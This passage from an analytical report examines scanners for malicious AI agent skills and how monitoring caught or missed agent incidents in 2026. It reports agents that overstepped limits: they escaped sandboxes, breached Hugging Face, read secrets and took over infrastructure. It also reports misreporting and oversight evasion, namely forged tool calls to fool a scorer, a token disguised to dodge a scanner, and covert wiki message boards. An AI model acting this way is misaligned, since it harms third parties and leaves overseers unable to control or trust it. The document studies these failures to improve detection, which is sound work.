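| VirusTotal | 1,847 (4.4%) | 3,228 (12.7%) | 150 (72.8%) | 5,225 (7.7%) |
| Static analysis | 1,355 (3.2%) | 3,053 (12.0%) | 26 (12.6%) | 4,434 (6.6%) |
| SkillSpector | 13,633 (32.7%) | 19,209 (75.3%) | 14 (6.8%) | 32,856 (48.7%) |
| None of them | 26,470 (63.4%) | 5,333 (20.9%) | 50 (24.3%) | 31,853 (47.2%) |

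At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, or 52.8% of the marketplace. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and all three flagged 468, or 0.69% of the marketplace. For each pair of scanners, Koc and colleagues divided the number of skills that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged, and the result was never above 10.4%. They also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two scanners agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was between 0.045 and 0.082.

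The overlap percentages make the disagreement look larger than it is. SkillSpector flagged about seven times as many skills as static analysis, so the overlap between them would be only 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did. The last column of this table gives the maximum possible overlap for each pair.

| Pair | Flagged by both | Flagged by at least one | Overlap | Highest possible overlap |
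|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 9,073 | 6.5% | 84.9% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 34,795 | 9.4% | 15.9% |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 33,779 | 10.4% | 13.5% |

SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged and 63% of those that VirusTotal flagged. Both figures are higher than the 49% it flagged overall, but a scanner that flags about half of all skills will overlap fairly often with any other scanner. The clearest divergence is between VirusTotal and static analysis, which flagged similar numbers of skills but had only 586 in common, compared with about 340 if each had flagged skills at random.

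### Different risks or different errors

Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they detect different risks. SkillSpector's results support this. Its most common finding, in 9,641 skills, is that a skill has more access than it needs, which antivirus engines aren't designed to detect. SkillSpector gave its highest risk score to a skill that uses the user's existing login to copy their meeting notes to local files. ClawScan classified the same skill as clean because the skill openly discloses what it does. The two results are compatible, since a skill can accurately disclose what it does and still have access to a lot of private data.

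The most striking evidence from Koc and colleagues is that SkillSpector flagged only 6.8% of the malicious skills, while VirusTotal flagged 72.8%. They take this as a sign that malware lies mostly outside SkillSpector's view, but the figures are weak support because, as the paper itself mentions, 192 of the 206 malicious skills have no SkillSpector result. SkillSpector flagged all 14 of the others, so the 6.8% is almost no evidence of what it can detect. Fewer than 2% of skills across the whole marketplace lack a result, so something specific to the malicious ones must have prevented the scan. ClawHub may have blocked them before SkillSpector ran.

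VirusTotal's 72.8% is also hard to interpret, because ClawScan receives VirusTotal's result before it classifies a skill. A skill may have been labeled "malicious" partly because VirusTotal flagged it.

Some of the disagreement is probably due to errors. ClawScan rated as clean 1,847 of the skills that VirusTotal had flagged, more than a third of them. The scanners look for different things, but that explains this less easily than it explains the meeting-notes skill, because a VirusTotal alert is supposed to be evidence of malware or a bad reputation. In many of these cases, either VirusTotal raised a false alarm or ClawScan dismissed a correct one, and the data can't show which.

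The same figures cast doubt on VirusTotal's very low false positive rate in MalSkillBench, whose harmless skills had all passed ClawHub's screening. If that screening included VirusTotal, it would have removed most of the skills that VirusTotal flags.

People would have to examine a sample of the disputed skills to separate errors from differences in scope, which Koc and colleagues suggest for a later version of the dataset, with extra weight on cases where the scanners conflict. The results already show that simple rules for combining these scanners work badly. Blocking every skill that any scanner flags would remove more than half of the marketplace. Requiring all three to agree would stop at most 14 of the 206 malicious skills, because SkillSpector has results for only those 14.

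### Counts and campaigns since June

ESET examined nearly 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026, according to *ESET tracks rise in malicious AI skills and adaptable malware*, a summary Brownie2019 posted on a security forum. It found tens of thousands of suspicious skills and thousands of malicious ones. If "thousands" means fewer than 10,000, about 1% or less were malicious. This is the largest sample so far, but the summary doesn't explain how ESET distinguished malicious skills from suspicious ones.

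VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports the latest large count, from October. VirusTotal classified 6,637 of 35,878 submitted skills (18.5%) as malicious. People often upload a file because they already distrust it, so this share can't be applied to a marketplace.

VirusTotal found no malicious code in 62% of the malicious skills, where the harm lay in plain-language instructions to the agent. In February, all 76 skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious contained malicious code. Attackers may have moved from malware to instructions, but part of the difference could come from definitions, because Snyk also found malicious commands inside instruction files. VirusTotal reports that attackers hid the instruction from human readers in only 90 of the 6,637 skills (1.4%). In most of the others, a person who read the files could have seen it, though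 it might have looked routine.

Attackers have also turned to skills.sh, which now lists more than a million skills. In February, Snyk found no critical issues there, but it scanned only the 100 most used skills. In August, Zenity Labs reported that attackers had copied existing skills and later added credential-stealing code to the copies. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports 1.7 million downloads for one family of these copies. There may be far fewer victims than downloads, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate download figures.

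The most recent campaign, TrojanPony, targets people who use coding agents. Since July, an attacker has published "improved" copies of popular skills that install a password stealer on Windows. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the company AIR Security counted 487 public code repositories that still contained the malware on 26 November. Of these, 413 were forks (copies that GitHub users make of someone else's repository), so the attacker created far fewer than 487. Another 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had used a stolen access token to alter them. Both this article and Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* report that one malicious skill was still listed on skills.sh after passing three security scans.

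### How often an alert is right

Suppose a detector catches 97% of malicious skills and flags 2% of harmless ones, roughly the rates SkillDetonate achieved on artificial skills. If a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious, the detector flags 97 malicious skills and 198 harmless ones. About a third of its 295 alerts are for malicious skills.

In general, if *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false positive rate, the share of alerts that are right is

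*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The table applies this to the same detector at three rates. The first is close to Koi's, and the last is the share that ClawScan classified as malicious.

| Malicious share | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,164 of 1,200 | 176 of 8,800 | 87% |
| 1% | 97 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 33% |
| 0.3% | 29 of 30 | 199 of 9,970 | 13% |

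The detector is equally good in each row. A company that tested it on ClawHub in early February would have found its alerts very reliable, but might have found them less so a few months later. Clean results, however, become more reliable as the malicious share falls. At a malicious share of 12%, about one in 240 skills that pass is malicious, compared with one in 3,200 at 1%.

The calculation assumes that the detector is equally likely to catch each malicious skill. This was far from true in Koi's sample, where 98% of the malicious skills were near-copies of one another. A detector that recognised the ClawHavoc pattern would have caught almost all of them, and one that didn't would have caught at most six.

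The right response to an alert that has a one-in-three chance of being correct depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The developer who wants help with a library upgrade can choose another skill. A marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would turn away two honest authors for each malicious skill it stopped, so it would do better to have people review the alerts first. On the 67,453 skills in ClawHub's May snapshot, this detector would flag about 1,350 harmless ones, a manageable number to review compared with the 25,504 that ClawScan labelled suspicious.

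## What monitoring recorded in incidents and in daily use

A marketplace can hold back a flagged skill while people review it, but staff have to interpret alerts about a running agent while it keeps working. OpenAI faced this problem repeatedly in the summer of 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### OpenAI's alerts

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes without direct internet access but let them install software from an internal package service, much like the registry in the library example. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been using that service since May to leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

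| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages through the package service, and agents using the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a port sweep, a search for services that accept connections | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 5 July | A monitor raised an alert after the package service failed | Staff found a serious compromise, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
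| 11–13 July | OpenAI reports no alert while agents broke into Hugging Face | Testing continued |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual identity-related requests | Staff stopped the ExploitGym runs and linked them to the breach the next day |

The security tool worked on 27 June, and responders correctly found that agents in an ExploitGym run were exchanging messages through the package service and using it to move through the network. The on-call staff then decided they didn't need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but a port sweep probably looks less alarming during a test where agents are told to attack software. The agents had gained administrator rights over the package service the day before, and over the following week they took lasting control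 of it.

The outage on 4 July made the compromise hard to overlook. Responders found an unauthorised account and other changes that only an administrator could have made, so they revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. But OpenAI says the leaders of this response didn't know about the message board, even though the responders on 27 June had identified it and another team had seen an agent using it in May. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

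According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI already used language models to monitor the reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these evaluations. The alert that led to a full response came six days after the breach ended and concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store and took control of the machine that ran their container. Some of the secrets were credentials used by the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Anyone who holds them may be able to interfere with the monitoring, though OpenAI reports no attempt to do so.

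### What Hugging Face's investigation added

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access on 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and the agents' transcripts confirm that they lost access that day.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone's account at an outside company. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the host name of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation.

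Each company therefore had evidence that the other needed. Hugging Face could see what the intruders had taken, but only OpenAI had the transcripts that contained the reasons for the attack, and apparently no one was checking them for an attack on Hugging Face.

### METR's review of the transcripts

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

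The transcripts were the best evidence of motive. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Agents had found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they got them. A record of files and connections could not have shown which motive they had. The agents were also often candid. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized".

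The surviving records had several gaps:

- The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR had to estimate them, and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset. After trying to trace 100 random messages to the actions that wrote them, METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.
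- Agents also communicated elsewhere, including through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages they exchanged through the package service.
- OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained access that might have let them alter it. METR saw agents try to delete messages but found no case where they succeeded.

Agents forged parts of their trajectories, which is a more serious problem for anyone who relies on those records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain a tool call in which the agent made one command appear to run while a different one ran. The forgeries METR found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the same transcripts. METR can't rule out subtler forgeries, which would be harder to find. The agents' stated aim was to fool the test's automatic scorer, not human investigators.

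OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because METR worked from transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Perhaps OpenAI means that agents never altered a log after the harness had stored it, while METR counts false results that entered the log during the run. Either could mislead a monitor that reads the log.

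An independent record of system calls could have exposed a forged tool call. But two agents had taken full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, so a recorder on those machines would have had to send its records elsewhere before the agents could interfere with it.

METR couldn't read all the transcripts itself, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, with about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. The model made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, and METR's researchers could check only part of its work. Instances of the same model had also made up about 5% of the attacking agents. METR found no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but doubts it would have noticed a lie. This is a good reason to also keep compact, independent records, which investigators can use to check an AI's summary of the transcripts.

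### OpenAI's changes and its estimate

OpenAI has since begun adding sensors that detect when a program on a host gains unexpected privileges or behaves unusually. Its research systems will share a baseline of monitoring that covers identities, networks and administrative changes. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which serve the same purpose as decoy credentials, and tools for finding and stopping every run of a particular evaluation or type of agent.

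The largest change is probably in how staff must respond. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI now requires a model to monitor the reasoning in all training and evaluation where an agent at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor identifies a problem. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

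At Hugging Face, agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code on one worker to controlling parts of several clusters of machines, so a response within an hour would have been fast enough to matter. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, and it doesn't say how much of that improvement is in the monitor it used for the estimate. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's developers had not studied.

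The estimate also assumes that someone would have stopped the run after being paged, but nobody did after the alert on 27 June. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is meant to solve this problem, but the company has not published how often the monitor raises false alarms. If staff get several false alarms a night, they will feel pressure to dismiss alerts quickly.

OpenAI also tested auto-review, a Codex feature in which another model checks tool calls that need extra permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. This is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI already offered auto-review to customers. Still, ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so OpenAI would also need to count the permitted attacks that auto-review would have blocked.

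Monitoring that relies on a model's reasoning may become less effective with newer models. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI found the reasoning of its Astra model reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour than that of earlier models. A monitor would then have to rely more on the agent's actions, which would make independent records of those actions more valuable.

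### Monitoring by models in daily use

Before the breach, OpenAI used its reasoning monitors mainly on its employees' coding agents. Its March 2026 system ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and flagged actions that departed from the user's intent or broke company policy. It reviewed tens of millions of interactions, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. That volume shows that this kind of monitoring is practical for a company, but not how accurate it is.

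OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later monitor, which OpenAI built after an experimental model misbehaved in internal use. The model could work on a problem for very long periods, and it looked for ways around obstacles that had made earlier models stop. In one case, its instructions were to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted them publicly on GitHub. In another, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model, so the model disguised the token. It wrote in its comments to the user that it did this to avoid the scanner.

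OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops, because each step may look acceptable on its own. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI tested the monitor and other new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI gives no numbers. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the comparison was not exact.

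Some of the misses look more serious than that label suggests. In one, the model explored other running servers without a good reason and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it tried to stop every program it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. These attempts did little harm partly because they failed. A monitor should be judged on whether it recognises the attempt, since the next one might succeed.

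In a statement published on 20 July, OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. On the same day, its responders linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. Both can be true, because a good record in one part of a company reveals little about the rest. The statement concerned the monitored internal use of one model, and the breach came from evaluations without such monitoring.

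OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt users less. Letting the user dismiss an alert makes sense when the model has misunderstood a task, but it would have been less useful in Anthropic's phishing exercise, where the deceived employee might well have told Claude to continue.

### A developer's machine

Even a detailed record can leave investigators unsure whether anything bad happened. Elastic describes a Mac that was running Claude Code on 23 July 2026. Analysts found the Mac in two ways, through a domain with a poor reputation and through a group of alerts about its behaviour.

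The record showed Claude Code starting shells that logged in to a web application through a free tunnel service, which gives a program on a laptop a public web address. The shells retrieved spending figures, opened another tunnel and installed background jobs to keep the connection alive after a restart. The session ran with options that reduced permission prompts.

Several rules flagged the unusual destinations, the programs the agent started and the background jobs, but no rule covered the whole sequence. The machine had also produced alerts for three days beforehand, mostly about tunnel and VPN software that has legitimate uses. An analyst who reviewed the alerts one at a time could easily have dismissed each one.

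Taken together, the alerts looked more like an attack, but they also fit a developer using an agent to publish a private dashboard and check that it works. The login password was visible in the record, the repeated attempts to connect resembled malware contacting its controller, and some status messages were in Cyrillic script. Elastic rightly left both explanations open. The script of a status message, for example, is very weak evidence of whether its author is an attacker.

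The analysis lacked the developer's instructions to Claude. Asking the developer, or reading the prompt if someone had kept it, would probably have settled the matter faster than further analysis of processes and domains. The developer would still have needed to close the tunnel if the company had not approved it, because it exposed an internal application to the internet.

Elastic found the same ambiguity with credentials. One of its rules fired when Claude Code read its own access token from a Mac's keychain, which is documented behaviour. On another machine, security software blocked a Cursor agent that tried to extract decrypted keychain entries and search them for other services' tokens. An alert for keychain access is more useful if it identifies the entry the agent tried to read.

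### The wiki incident

Outsiders discovered another OpenAI incident without access to the company's logs. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had turned DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers, into a message board. The agents were working on timed web research tasks and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their sandbox's restrictions.

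*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how researchers looked for traces of AI agents on the internet. They asked Kimi K3, a language model, what kinds of website agents might be able to write to, and then searched for examples. Wikis keep earlier versions of their pages, so the researchers could reconstruct much of what the agents had written even after a moderator deleted it.

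| Date in 2026 | Activity |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on another wiki |
| 24 May | They begin posting on DSEwiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices and starts cleaning up |
| 16 June | A week of about 13,000 edits begins |
| 19 June | Agents notice the deletions and create backup pages |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's own network appear |
| 22 June | The edits stop |
| 1–2 July | A last burst of edits appears, on a different topic |

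The wiki's history contained about 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Some names mentioned OpenAI, which proves little because anyone can choose a name. The visits from OpenAI's network were better evidence, especially because the edits stopped the next day. The researchers also found requests from ChatGPT's page-fetching tool, according to TechSpot. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September, the day after the report appeared.

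Public posts can't show the agents' instructions or what they considered and decided not to post. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) inferred that OpenAI was probably testing the agents' hacking abilities. Web research explains the posts much better, since the agents mostly shared answers and links, but only their transcripts could confirm this.

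The first count was also incomplete. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers began finding more sites within hours. By 9 September, outsiders had found similar activity on 12 more websites, some of it from before and some from after the period the original report covered, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI had allowed these agents to use the web, so a list of destinations alone would not have shown whether an agent was posting on a wiki or reading one. But the visits on 21 June suggest that someone at OpenAI found out while the agents were still active. Nolan writes that OpenAI's statement didn't say what it had known or when. The discovery may have come from internal monitoring, a complaint or chance.

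The company said it had not handled the wiki as a security incident because it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question". As with the message board in the package service, people seem to have noticed the behaviour but not reported it to a team that would treat it as urgent.

### Anthropic's audit

Anthropic found its own incidents by reviewing records of past evaluation runs. It audited 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to The Next Web. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests.

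Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real, and found no attempt at concealment.

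These incidents are hard to detect with a monitor that checks whether an agent follows its instructions. The tests asked for attacks, so the harmful run and the intended one could look much the same in the transcript until the agent came across a sign that its target was real. Detection is easier with a network monitor because, if a test should run entirely inside a simulation, any successful connection to the outside is a fault, whatever the agent meant to do.

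An automated alert on 27 June led staff to part of OpenAI's problem before the breach, and the one on 19 July led them to the rest. The Next Web therefore goes a little too far in arguing that the two companies' automated systems have never detected an agent breakout, and that manual audits and outside researchers found them all. It is right that no automated alert prevented the harm. It also criticises OpenAI's costly new monitoring for missing the activity on DSEwiki, but that activity had already ended if OpenAI introduced the monitoring after the July breach.

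Anthropic's audit shows why records are worth keeping even if nobody reads them at the time. Investigators can search them once an incident elsewhere reveals what to look for. But the audit's four incidents in 141,006 runs don't give a reliable rate, because one incident may involve several runs and an audit can miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to search for.

### Incidents that companies report themselves

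On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which contains rules for disclosing misbehaviour by its models and six reports from the previous six months. According to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026), the company also introduced a process for employees to report safety problems internally. This process could help early signs of such problems, such as the message board in the package service, reach the right people.

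OpenAI's disclosures that month included the case of the agent that uploaded data to a public text-sharing site to get a web address it could cite. In a network log, this upload could look exactly like a theft. The trajectory shows that the motive was harmless, but anyone who found the page could still have read the data. The right response would therefore be much the same as for a theft, which is to delete the page and replace any keys it contained. The motive matters more for preventing the next case, because better instructions about citations might help here but would not stop an attacker.

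Like the DNS disclosures, a report of this kind shows that something can happen, and other companies can use it to check whether their monitors would have caught the same thing. The report can't show how often this happens unless the company also says how many runs it searched, how it searched them and how many cases it probably missed. A company with good monitoring may report more incidents than one with poor monitoring, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean worse agents.

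OpenAI also chooses what to emphasise. It deserves credit for describing the mistaken decision of 27 June in its technical report, but the report's table of key events omits that alert. OpenAI's shorter public account says that a team had seen early signs in May, but not that a security alert had reached responders two weeks before the breach.

Outside review helps, but OpenAI set the limits of METR's review. The review covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and the later attack on its systems. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups like METR depend on AI companies for continued access.

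METR partly concedes the point. It stands by its conclusions but says that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. The review still produced findings awkward for OpenAI, including the forged tool calls. It provides good evidence about how the agents behaved during the attack, but almost none about why OpenAI's staff failed to stop them.

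Mandatory reporting could give companies less control over what they disclose. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, says the American transparency laws passed so far would not have covered these events.

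A reporting duty is of limited use if the records are poor. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also recommends what information developers should keep and give to investigators on request, and treats an agent's reasoning as one way to identify the cause of an incident. The Hugging Face case shows that transcripts should also include the exact time of every action. Without those times, it is much harder to match what an agent said it was doing with network records and the victim's logs.
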